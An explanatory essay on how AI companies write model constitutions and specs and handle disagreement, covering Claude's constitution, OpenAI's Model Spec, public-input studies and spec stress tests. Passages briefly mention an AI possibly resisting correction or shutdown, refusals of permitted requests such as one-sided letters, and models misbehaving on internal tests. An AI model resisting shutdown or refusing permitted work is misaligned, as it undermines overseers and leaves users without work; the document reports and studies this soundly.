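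In April 2025, Meta's Oversight Board ruled on two videos about transgender people, one showing a confrontation over the use of a women's bathroom. The majority agreed with Meta that both videos could stay up. A minority would have removed them, and the board published the minority's reasons alongside the majority's, so Meta or a later panel can consult them when reconsidering the policy. Meta must carry out the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, and it must respond publicly to the board's wider recommendations.

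The board does not name the members of the minority or of the panel. This protects them from the pressures that may have affected Elizabeth Blackburn and her colleagues on President Bush's council, and it makes it harder for members to dissent merely to please their own supporters. But decisions usually refer only to "a minority", so readers cannot tell whether one person disagreed or several, or whether the same people dissent every time. The board could publish the number of dissenters and still protect them by withholding their names.

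The *International AI Safety Report* describes disagreements among experts. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, which appeared in February 2026. That edition reports, for instance, that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think automation could substantially reduce employment and wages.

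The first edition, published in January 2025, covered the risk that people might lose control of advanced AI, a question close to the one the EU group had reduced to a footnote. It reported that some experts found this implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It also discussed the evidence behind these views, so readers can work out which new findings would favour one view over another, but it does not give the number of experts who hold each.

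The contributors to Bengio's report can stop at describing three opinions because the report summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. The EU group, however, was writing guidance, and a company that read even a full account of its dispute over facial identification would not have known whether to install the cameras.

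## How Anthropic and OpenAI handle disagreement when they write

Anthropic and OpenAI train and test models against what they write, so they cannot just describe three opinions, as Bengio's contributors can. If their staff or advisers disagree about a passage, somebody at the company has to choose the wording. Both companies publish the finished document, but much less about the objections they rejected.

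### Who writes Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced a short list of principles for Claude with a 79-page constitution that explains the reasons for its guidance. Amanda Askell leads the company's work on Claude's character, and Carlsmith was one of the constitution's principal authors. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had also asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that the acknowledgements name fifteen external contributors. Two are Catholic clergymen, a Californian pastor with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

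Anthropic lists the people who advised it, but does not appear to have published their objections or its replies. Readers can't tell from the list whether a reviewer liked the whole text or thought one passage was badly wrong.

At Yale Law School in March 2026, an audience member asked how Anthropic makes decisions about its constitution. Carlsmith, speaking only for himself, called the process "pretty informal". He said there are discussions, an organisation chart and "final deciders", as at other private companies. He added that Anthropic might need a more formal process as these documents become more consequential.

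Giving some people the final say prevents a single objector from holding up the text or forcing everyone into vague language, which was the problem the nine people drafting guidance on tube feeding faced. But an informal process doesn't require the deciders to write down why they rejected an objection.

In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praises the constitution but complains that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changing it or who must approve a change. He thinks it is much too early to make the text hard to amend. He would settle for a promise that Anthropic will always consult at least Askell and the latest Claude Opus model, and will say so publicly if it overrides either.

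Andy Hall, a political economist who helped Meta design oversight of its content moderation, makes the more basic objection that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can also rewrite it (in a post excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*, 2026). Countries usually divide these jobs, so a citizen who loses an argument in the legislature may still win it in court, whereas an adviser who loses an argument with Anthropic can't appeal to anyone else.

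### What Anthropic admits it has not settled

Anthropic writes in the constitution that it expects parts of its current thinking to look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong" later. It also describes several open problems, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and also not to resist being corrected or shut down, and it concedes that these aims can conflict. It imposes a few absolute prohibitions but accepts that they may seem arbitrary in a particular case. It also leaves open what a company and its model owe each other.

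Admitting uncertainty is different from recording a disagreement. Suppose nine authors write, "We are uncertain whether Claude has moral status." All nine may be unsure, or five may be fairly confident that it has none and four fairly confident that it has some. In the second case, there are already two sets of arguments that readers could examine, but readers can't tell that from the word "we."

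Readers can find some disputed provisions by comparing the two companies' documents. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, note that OpenAI allows its models to tell some white lies, while Anthropic forbids them almost completely. Someone who reads only one of the documents may not realise that a competitor's staff weighed the same considerations and reached a different conclusion.

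Outsiders can also publish objections, and Anthropic invited them to do so when it released the constitution. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, written by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues on behalf of the Integrity Institute, recommends that Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic drew on that declaration for its 2023 principles, so it could presumably explain why it now relies more on its own account of good character, but it did not promise to answer the criticism it invited.

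### The meetings with religious groups

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 2026) reported dialogues with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists interested in philosophy, counts more than a dozen meetings. About 15 Christian thinkers visited Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters in late March. They discussed whether a model threatened with shutdown is more like a tool about to go silent or a creature facing death, and whether a model could in some sense be a child of God. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants.

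Anthropic says it wants to learn how good character forms, not to give Claude any one tradition's worldview. It hopes the conversations will influence the values it trains into Claude, the behaviour it tests and the constitution.

One conversation has already led to an experiment. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Anthropic's researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when it had the tool. The researchers do not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

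Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* describes the easy criticism of these meetings as "ethics washing", in which Anthropic borrows the moral seriousness of religion to improve its reputation. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part, rejects the charge. He found the company sincere and thinks religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if it were not. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, is more sceptical. She wonders whether it makes sense to ask if executives mean what they say, and suggests judging what they do, with their business incentives in mind.

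Véliz's test is more useful to outsiders, who cannot observe sincerity. The evidence on that test is mixed. The reminder tool shows that Anthropic acted on something it heard, but the tool helps Claude keep the commitments it already has. Neither the company nor the participants have pointed to a clause that changed because somebody objected to it. Green recalls that people at his meeting were keen to listen but unsure what to do with the information afterwards.

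Anthropic also made conflict less likely by starting with character. If it asks a rabbi and a Buddhist teacher how people learn to be honest under pressure, it can use both answers, whereas their answers about what Claude should tell someone considering assisted dying may conflict, and the company would then have to choose. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission similarly started with the safety of cloning, a topic to which people who disagreed about much else could contribute.

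Cosmos Institute argues that when the traditions do conflict, the model reconciles their claims internally, before the user sees anything. A patient who asks Claude about assisted dying would then get an answer that already reflects somebody's weighing of the religious and secular arguments, with no indication of which ones were outweighed.

### How OpenAI's staff reach agreement

OpenAI gives more detail about its procedure. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and many more, from departments such as research, product, safety, policy and law, have commented. A broad group from across the company approves final updates. OpenAI also collects public comments and publishes successive versions, so outsiders can see how the wording changes, but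 not which employees objected to a change or what the approving group does when it is divided.

OpenAI calls it a "pleasant surprise" that "real consensus is often possible", especially when the writers describe the trade-offs precisely enough to make a disagreement concrete. It wants the Model Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language".

In one example from OpenAI's Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first challenges the ethics of the business. Employees who had all accepted a phrase like "respect the user's choices" might discover from this case that they disagreed, while others might find that they had only been arguing about words. A reader who thinks AI models should discourage people from selling cigarettes can tell at once that OpenAI decided against that view.

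This is good advice for any drafting body, and the people drafting guidance on tube feeding did the opposite when they settled on the word "dignity". But OpenAI doesn't say how often its staff reached consensus or describe a case in which they failed to. Agreement is probably easier for them because they have all chosen to work for the same company. It probably also helps that the Spec usually describes behaviour OpenAI expects to achieve within about three months, so the writers can put off questions about more distant systems.

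OpenAI can avoid other disputes by letting users decide. It divides the Spec into hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which users or developers can change. One person can ask for blunt criticism and another for gentle encouragement, and neither has to persuade the other. This works less well when the consequences fall on somebody else. For example, if a campaign manager could switch on political messages tailored to individual voters, the voters who received them would have had no say in the setting.

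### Asking the public in 2023

Both companies have also asked members of the public what they want from AI models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles. They chose the participants to be representative in age, gender, income and geography.

Participants also voted on each other's suggestions through Polis, an online platform that identifies groups of people who tend to vote alike. The organisers kept statements that had support across these groups and left out those that divided them, so a simple majority was not enough. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of an equally large second group would have 55 per cent support overall but still count as divisive.

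The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that the two lists overlapped by roughly half. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did as well as the other model on tests of language and reasoning.

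Abiri, a law professor, prefers to describe the result as 50 per cent divergence. He criticises Anthropic for showing that public input works and then publishing a constitution in 2026 that does not mention the experiment. The criticism is reasonable, but divergence need not mean conflict. A principle may appear on only one list because the people who wrote the other did not think of it.

The experiment showed that ordinary people could produce principles good enough to train a model. Before training, the organisers removed the statements on which participants disagreed, so the experiment did not show how to handle disagreement. The resulting list made the participants seem more united than they were, and it gave the model no guidance on some of the subjects where they disagreed most.

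### OpenAI's study of 2025

Two years later OpenAI tried a different method, described in *Collective alignment* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English from 19 countries, roughly a third of them living in the United States. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects instead of commenting on the Model Spec. Every prompt came with four possible answers, one from the model GPT-4o and three that the researchers had generated to reflect different realistic opinions. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices.

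OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. When that model was GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Four answers form six pairs. If OpenAI counted the pairs in which a person and the ranker preferred the same answer, random rankings would agree half the time on average, and 80 per cent would mean agreeing on slightly fewer than five pairs in six. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. Another model might interpret a vague sentence differently. The ranker's earlier training also included human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to what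 people like.

An average also hides how much participants disagreed with one another. For example, a ranker might pick the cautious answer over the permissive one on each of ten prompts. Average agreement with the ranker would be 80 per cent if four in five people preferred the cautious answer every time. It would also be 80 per cent if everybody preferred it on six prompts and people split evenly on the other four, in which case four of the ten rules would divide the public evenly.

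OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements between the participants and the ranker into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated method, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested changes, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other method, a researcher read the participants' reasons and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether the participants' comments supported the intention behind each change. The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want a model to consider indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method had missed.

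The team sorted the proposals into clarifications, where people wanted something the Spec already implied, and changes of principle, where they wanted something it did not. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some for the next version, deferring others, and setting aside the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI warned that changes to higher-authority rules were less likely to succeed. It never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

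The reviewers had some good reasons not to follow the participants' preferences automatically. The participants had ranked answers to specific prompts and may not have considered what would happen if millions of users got the same service. Someone may see no harm in one tailored campaign letter and still object to a system that sends ten million of them. OpenAI mentions large-scale targeted persuasion as a concern behind its existing policy.

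It also notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or users' emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI's expert council on well-being later warned the company about both dangers. OpenAI published the caveat along with the participants' preferences, but the public learned of the council's warning from a newspaper.

OpenAI acted only on disagreement between the participants and the Spec. It focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and left disagreement among the participants for future research. It accepted that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggested that later work might offer several defaults for people with different values.

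This choice favours the existing text. If most participants dislike a rule, their view can become a proposal, but an even split produces no proposal, so the company's wording stays even though half of them may object to it. OpenAI did release the data, so other researchers can find out which prompts divided people and how. Anthropic does not appear to have released anything comparable from its meetings with religious groups.

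### Should elected governments decide instead?

Carlsmith describes several ways for people outside a company to influence its model constitution. Experts and members of the public can comment, and governments can regulate. Users can adjust the model's behaviour, though he says no user should be able to switch off the ban on helping to build biological weapons. Customers can choose between companies with different constitutions, but he notes that the industry is so expensive to enter that there are only three or four leading companies.

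Carlsmith argues that if these documents should reflect the democratic will, the best place to look for it is the process by which democracies pass laws. He calls that process "battle-tested" and thinks it is a much better source than a focus group or a set of experts. The 2025 study illustrates why, since OpenAI chose the prompts, generated the answers, interpreted the results and decided which proposals to adopt. Unlike voters, the participants could not add a question to the agenda or remove anyone who ignored them.

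Carlsmith cautions that governments have to act, and he thinks they have done far too little so far. He adds that even if American democracy took full charge of AI constitutions, it would not represent everyone AI affects, because they live all over the world. Surveys have an advantage here because they can include people who have no vote in American elections. OpenAI's survey included people in Kenya, India and Chile, though it gave them no power over the result.

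Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that the heads of AI companies may currently be better placed than elected leaders to organise a global deliberation. It concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those constitutions bound governments and could be amended through public institutions, whereas people outside Anthropic and OpenAI cannot force either company to change its text.

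Carlsmith does not want governments to take complete control of AI either, because a single branch that controlled such a powerful technology without checks could use it for tyranny. He prefers something closer to the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines but does not make them.

A dispute in early 2026 shows why it matters which part of a government is acting. In Abiri's account, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's constitution for Claude played no part, because the company does not necessarily train the models it supplies to the military on that document. Abiri concludes that questions about such uses should be settled by legislatures,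 treaties and the public rather than by one chief executive. An executive department's demand also lacks most of what Carlsmith values in democracy, since elected representatives have not debated and voted on it.

American law may prevent even a legislature from dictating the text. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers much of what these documents contain. Identifiable people write them to express a company's values, and the public reads and debates them as statements of those values. If Congress required every AI constitution to reject "wokeness", for example, courts would presume the law invalid because it regulates speech by its content, and the government would have to show that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law would also force companies to publish views they do not hold. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down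 a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

The government could respond that a constitution functions more like computer code than an editorial, though no court has settled the question. McMullan and Frazier think this argument might work for practical provisions, such as a requirement that a model make clear it is not a licensed lawyer, but they doubt it would work for passages about honesty or conscience. People are also most likely to disagree about values in those passages, so a legislature may have the least power over the wording where Carlsmith's argument for democratic authority is strongest.

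Legislators would still have other options. McMullan and Frazier think a law could regulate what AI systems do, for example by requiring an agent that carries out a contract to act in good faith, and let each company decide how to achieve that. Government departments could refuse to buy models whose constitutions do not meet their specifications. Congress could probably also require companies to publish their constitutions, because courts allow the government to demand factual, uncontroversial disclosures. It is less clear that Congress could make a company publish its staff's and advisers' objections, since those are opinions and some would be controversial.

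## What a model does with a clause its authors did not settle

A model constitution must be interpreted before it changes a model's behaviour, and other models do much of the interpreting. Anthropic has Claude write conversations in which the constitution is relevant, write answers that fit it, and rank possible answers. The company can then train later versions of Claude on this material.

Suppose a constitution includes the clause "respect voters' autonomy", and a user asks for a letter urging people to vote against a cap on rents. One answer is the letter alone, and another is the letter followed by the case for the cap. The model that ranks these answers has to decide which respects voters more, and the clause does not settle that. If the ranking model favors the second answer in thousands of similar comparisons, the next model will probably learn to add opposing arguments, a policy the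 authors never chose. They could discover it by checking a sample of the rankings, but only if somebody thought to look at political letters.

OpenAI argues that if a model's only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what the model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. OpenAI gives this as a reason for writing detailed rules.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the interpretation of a principle depends on which model applies it. Models wrote short principles to explain people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, and six models then applied principles of this kind to the pairs. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A single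 model that repeated the task agreed with itself 81 per cent of the time, so roughly eight points of the disagreement came from switching models and the rest from inconsistency within each model.

Principles can also conflict, and a list seldom explains how to combine them. Clifford and colleagues compared the answers a model chose after reading a whole list with the answers that the most principles favoured. The two matched 73 per cent of the time, and 78 per cent after the researchers discarded weak principles and rewrote ambiguous ones. Models had generated these lists of short principles. A constitution that explains its reasons, as Claude's does, may leave the model less to interpret.

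### The stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for unsettled clauses on a large scale. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but they tested OpenAI's Model Spec because they considered it the only detailed specification public at the time.

The researchers began with 3,307 values that others had found Claude expressing in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user's request that set the two values against each other. In one request, the user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats, so doing the task as instructed conflicts with what is good for the business. The models also wrote two other versions of each request, in which the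 user already leaned towards one of the values. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios, and they concentrated on about 300,000 that were different enough from one another.

Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it) and placed all twelve answers on it. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. The threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six models score 2 and six score 5. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

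The next step was to test whether disagreement pointed to faults in the text. Three models from different companies (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the whole Model Spec and graded the five OpenAI models' answers against it. An answer was flagged if at least two of the three judged that it broke the Spec or that its compliance was unclear.

| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | At least one of the five answers flagged | All five answers flagged |
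|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those with high disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those with high disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is unsurprising, because five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is better evidence of faults in the Spec. Zhang and colleagues sorted scenarios by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, and all five answers failed in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios with the least disagreement and 9.7 per cent of those with the most. If the Spec gave clear and consistent guidance, that share should have fallen as disagreement rose, because five very different answers should usually include one that complied. Someone looking for faults in the Spec would therefore do much better to start with the scenarios that produced the most disagreement, although even there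 at least one answer usually passed.

Some of these failures came from conflicting rules. The Spec told models to assume users have good intentions and to avoid providing dangerous information. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, refusing could break the first rule and helping could break the second.

Models can also give the same response and still conflict with the text. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Spec called for models to present views from any part of the spectrum of opinion, and that its example of the tobacco company's business plan seemed to favour helping. The Spec also called for accuracy, so the refusal was defensible. But a search only for disagreement between models would have missed this conflict between rules.

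### When the evaluators disagree

The three evaluators often reached different verdicts on the same answer. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37 per cent and o3 36 per cent. Any two of them agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the answers.

Those figures look better than they are, because evaluators sometimes agree by luck. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when several judges agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree. Here the evaluators flagged 40 per cent of answers on average. Two evaluators who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of the time. The real average was 72 per cent, so kappa is

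(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42.

The evaluators therefore achieved a little over two-fifths of the possible improvement on chance, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. The Spec required models to be factual but did not settle whether an omission could break that rule. The evaluator o3 found that the response complied because nothing in the curriculum was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet found that it violated the rule because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most of the disagreements came from different readings of the Spec rather than carelessness.

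The choice of evaluator also affects the main result. If one evaluator's objection had been enough to flag an answer, all five answers would have failed in 49 per cent of the scenarios with the most disagreement, instead of 9.7 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues cannot show that unclear wording caused the models to disagree. They acknowledge that models from different companies may differ because of their pretraining or alignment data. Comparing five models from one company only reduces this problem, since the five differ in size and age. OpenAI also says that training can lag behind changes to the Spec, so a model may violate a clear rule because it has not yet learned it. To isolate the effect of the wording, researchers would have to train copies of one model on two versions of a clause and compare them.

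The scenarios were also designed to be difficult, so the percentages do not show how often problems arise in ordinary use, and they describe the models and Spec of 2025. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026, when it reorganised its guidance around five values, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

### Using disagreement to repair a text

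In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) changed the text and kept the models the same, so they came closer to testing the wording itself. They work on AI security at Cisco, and their models labelled conversations as harassment, hate speech or non-violent crime rather than learning how to behave.

When models from different companies label a conversation differently, Berlin and Swanda's system traces the disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects the correction, and the models label the same conversations again. Berlin and Swanda's full definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines. They built it by merging a short public description, a workbook for human labellers and a classification prompt, then refined it with such corrections.

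The long definitions were tested on real ChatGPT conversations that had not been used to write them. With a one-paragraph definition, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether somebody intended harassment in 22.9 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 0.4 with the long definition. Disagreement fell for every model and category, and this 57-fold reduction was the largest. Wording can therefore greatly affect how consistently models apply a text, at least for this kind of task.

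Three leading models still disagreed in 191 cases under the long definitions. Berlin and Swanda examined a sample and found that most were ambiguous. Each model cited a different real passage, and a person could choose between them only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user. That is partly a value judgement, which the added detail had not settled.

Disagreement between models should therefore prompt the authors to review the clause, but it does not show whether the clause is unclear or the models are unreliable. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), which examines whether models can tell what an automated checker can verify, reports that models confidently contradicted one another and that the same model reversed itself when researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. Asking each model the same question several times, in different words, would help identify such unreliability.

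Agreement among models is even less informative. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which concerns software testing, warns that models share training data and habits, so they can easily make the same mistake. They can also agree on a question that divides people. If drafters edit a clause until every model reads it the same way, they may settle a moral dispute without noticing it. Each edit needs approval from someone who knows whether it clarifies what the drafters meant or favors what some of them wanted over what others wanted.

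### Marking a clause as contested

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose that a constitution show where people disagree. They have in mind national AI models, such as a Danish one for public services. A body of developers and citizens would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. "Underdetermined" means that the drafters deliberately leave a matter for later, for example because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

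Anyone taking part could ask for a provision to be marked as contested, but would have to show that the disagreement met three conditions:

- it persists after informed deliberation;
- it belongs to a constituency, meaning a recognisable group of people, and not just to individuals;
- it is about values, so evidence could not settle it.

The EU expert group's dispute over long-term risk would probably fail the third condition, because the group's members largely disagreed about what would happen. The objection to ending tube feeding would probably pass all three, since many religious people share it and no study of recovery rates would answer it.

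The second condition makes it harder for one stubborn member to keep a clause open. But it also excludes anyone who has a good new argument but no group's support yet. And it fits a company's staff less well than a national population, because employees do not usually represent constituencies.

A contested provision would contain a primary formulation and at least one minority formulation, with a record of who proposed each and why. All of them would have the same standing in the document. Beltoft and colleagues want the body that writes the primary text to write the minority text too. They expect minority text to be worse written otherwise, which they call "a quiet way of losing an argument". But a majority may then describe its opponents' view in a way that is easy to reject. On the fetal tissue panel of 1988, the opponents wrote their own dissent, and it was so thorough that the majority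 had to expand its report. Letting the minority approve the wording would preserve some of that pressure on the majority.

The drafting body would reconsider every contested provision at regular reviews. It could mark a provision as settled if the dispute had ended, or make the minority wording the primary one. The record would also show whether the same group lost every time, which a document with only the winning text can't show.

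Beltoft and colleagues used a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to test whether hostile participants could take over the process. Half the seats went to developers and half to citizens chosen at random. The process stayed reliable, with at least 90 per cent of adopted provisions harmless in at least 95 per cent of runs, until more than 55 per cent of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. This threshold overstates how robust the process is, because the simulation assumed that every developer was honest, so 55 per cent of citizens being hostile would give them only about 14 of the 50 seats on average. When developers held a quarter of the seats or fewer and at least three-quarters of citizens were hostile, typically almost everything adopted was harmful.

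Other simulated attackers flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested. The committee then recognised fewer than half of the genuine disputes on average, mainly because it ran out of time. It recognised 82 per cent when nobody was hostile. The simulation did not include separate constituencies. Beltoft and colleagues have not trained a model on a constitution with provisions marked as contested, so it is unknown how the marks would affect a model's behaviour.

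They deliberately leave the model's behaviour on an unsettled clause to the people who train and deploy it. They mention three options. The model could present the range of reasonable positions, follow the primary formulation unless a particular deployment adopts the minority one, or decline to act and refer the matter to a person. They argue, sensibly, that different provisions need different treatment, but this means the constitution covers only what to record. Unless somebody also chooses one of the three options for each contested clause, the model that grades the training data will have to choose between two formulations of equal standing.

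### Presenting every reasonable position

The first of those options is called Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of views people treat as acceptable in public debate. If a user asked whether a city should cap rents, a model following this approach would explain the main positions reasonable people hold without choosing among them.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two measures of success. Coverage is the share of people's actual positions that the model presents, and validity is the share of the model's positions that people actually hold. Suppose people hold five positions on rents, and a model presents three of them plus one that nobody holds. Its coverage is 60 per cent and its validity is 75 per cent. A model could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, but its validity would fall.

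Someone still has to decide which positions to list. Presenting many views is also different from giving a cautious, centrist answer. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

Overton pluralism works for questions that a model can answer with an explanation, but it is much less useful when the model has to act. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 American doctors 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, a psychiatric patient could be held against their will or discharged. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors supported either option, and agreement among the doctors was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.24).

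The models discussed both sides well, mentioning on average 86 per cent of the relevant values, with the two options given equal weight. But when the researchers put each case to each model ten times, the model usually recommended the same option every time, even in cases that split the doctors. The original instructions required a choice, but when Chandak and colleagues removed that requirement, about 99 per cent of answers still recommended one option.

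A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can ask another, who may have different priorities. If a hospital gives everyone the same model, each patient will read a balanced discussion and then get the same recommendation. A model could instead vary its recommendations to match the split among doctors, advising detention 55 per cent of the time if 55 per cent of doctors would. But then two patients in identical circumstances could be treated differently by chance, and few people would accept that as a way of respecting disagreement.

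Models can sometimes decline to choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing values, and every model did so in at least 48 per cent of comparisons. But declining also has consequences. The psychiatric patient either stays or leaves while the model explains that reasonable people disagree. An AI agent running a campaign's mailing list either sends a letter or does not, and giving the campaign's staff a fair summary of the debate makes no difference to the voters who receive the letter.

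### One clause in four versions

Political content was one of the main subjects on which participants in OpenAI's public-input study disagreed with its Model Spec, so a clause on political persuasion is a realistic test. Suppose a campaign volunteer asks a model for a letter that urges voters to reject a rent cap and leaves out every argument for the cap. The drafters could have written the clause in any of these ways.

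| Version | Wording | What the model does | Who has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | "Help people take part in politics while respecting voters' autonomy." | Writes the letter, adds opposing arguments or refuses, depending on its training | Mostly the model that graded the training data |
| Marked as contested | Primary: "Write one-sided political material on request." Minority: "Always include the main opposing arguments." | Follows whatever policy its trainers or deployers adopted for this clause | The drafters decided that the question is open; the trainers or deployers decided what happens meanwhile |
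| Default that users can change | "Present the main arguments on each side unless the user asks for only one." | Writes the letter | The drafters chose the starting point; the volunteer chose a one-sided letter |
| Fixed rule | "Never write one-sided political persuasion, whoever asks." | Refuses, and perhaps offers a balanced letter | The drafters, for every user |

With the vague standard, the volunteer may not realise that nobody at the company made the decision, because a trained model may refuse such letters so consistently that the refusal looks like company policy. Another company's model could treat the same request differently. Zhang and colleagues included a request from an undecided voter who asked whom to support for president and wanted one-sided reasons. GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris, and both answers differed sharply from those of most other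 models.

Marking the clause as contested lets the volunteer know that people disagree and why, but it doesn't produce a letter. A model that follows Overton pluralism could write the one-sided letter and separately explain the case for the cap to the volunteer. But supporters of the minority formulation want voters to see both sides, and the voters would see only the letter. The trainers could also let each deployer pick a formulation, but if a newspaper's assistant always included opposing arguments and a campaign company's did not, the volunteer could get the one-sided letter by switching products.

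The default makes it clearest who decided what, as long as the volunteer's wishes are clear. OpenAI (2025) distinguished two kinds of default in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. A model may set aside a "guideline" if the context suggests that the user would want it to, but it may set aside a "user-level" default only if somebody explicitly asks. OpenAI makes objectivity a user-level default so that a model does not start taking sides because it has guessed a user's politics. Under that rule, the volunteer would get a one-sided letter by asking for one, but not merely by mentioning the campaign.

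A default also works only if the model responds to the user's choice. When Mahajan and colleagues told models to follow a ranking of 16 values, this did not reliably bring the models' choices into line with the ranking, even though each model had supplied its own. A plain request for a one-sided letter is easier to follow than a long ranking, but developers would still need to test defaults before claiming that users are in control.

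The fixed rule needs the least agreement about reasons. One drafter may fear manipulation and another may only want to keep the company out of politics, but both can accept "never", which makes the rule an incompletely theorized agreement. Their different reasons will matter when somebody applies the rule to a student's speech for a school debate. The first drafter might allow the speech because it manipulates nobody, while the second might object if it was about a current election. Unless the drafters settle such cases in the text, the grading model will decide what counts as political persuasion.

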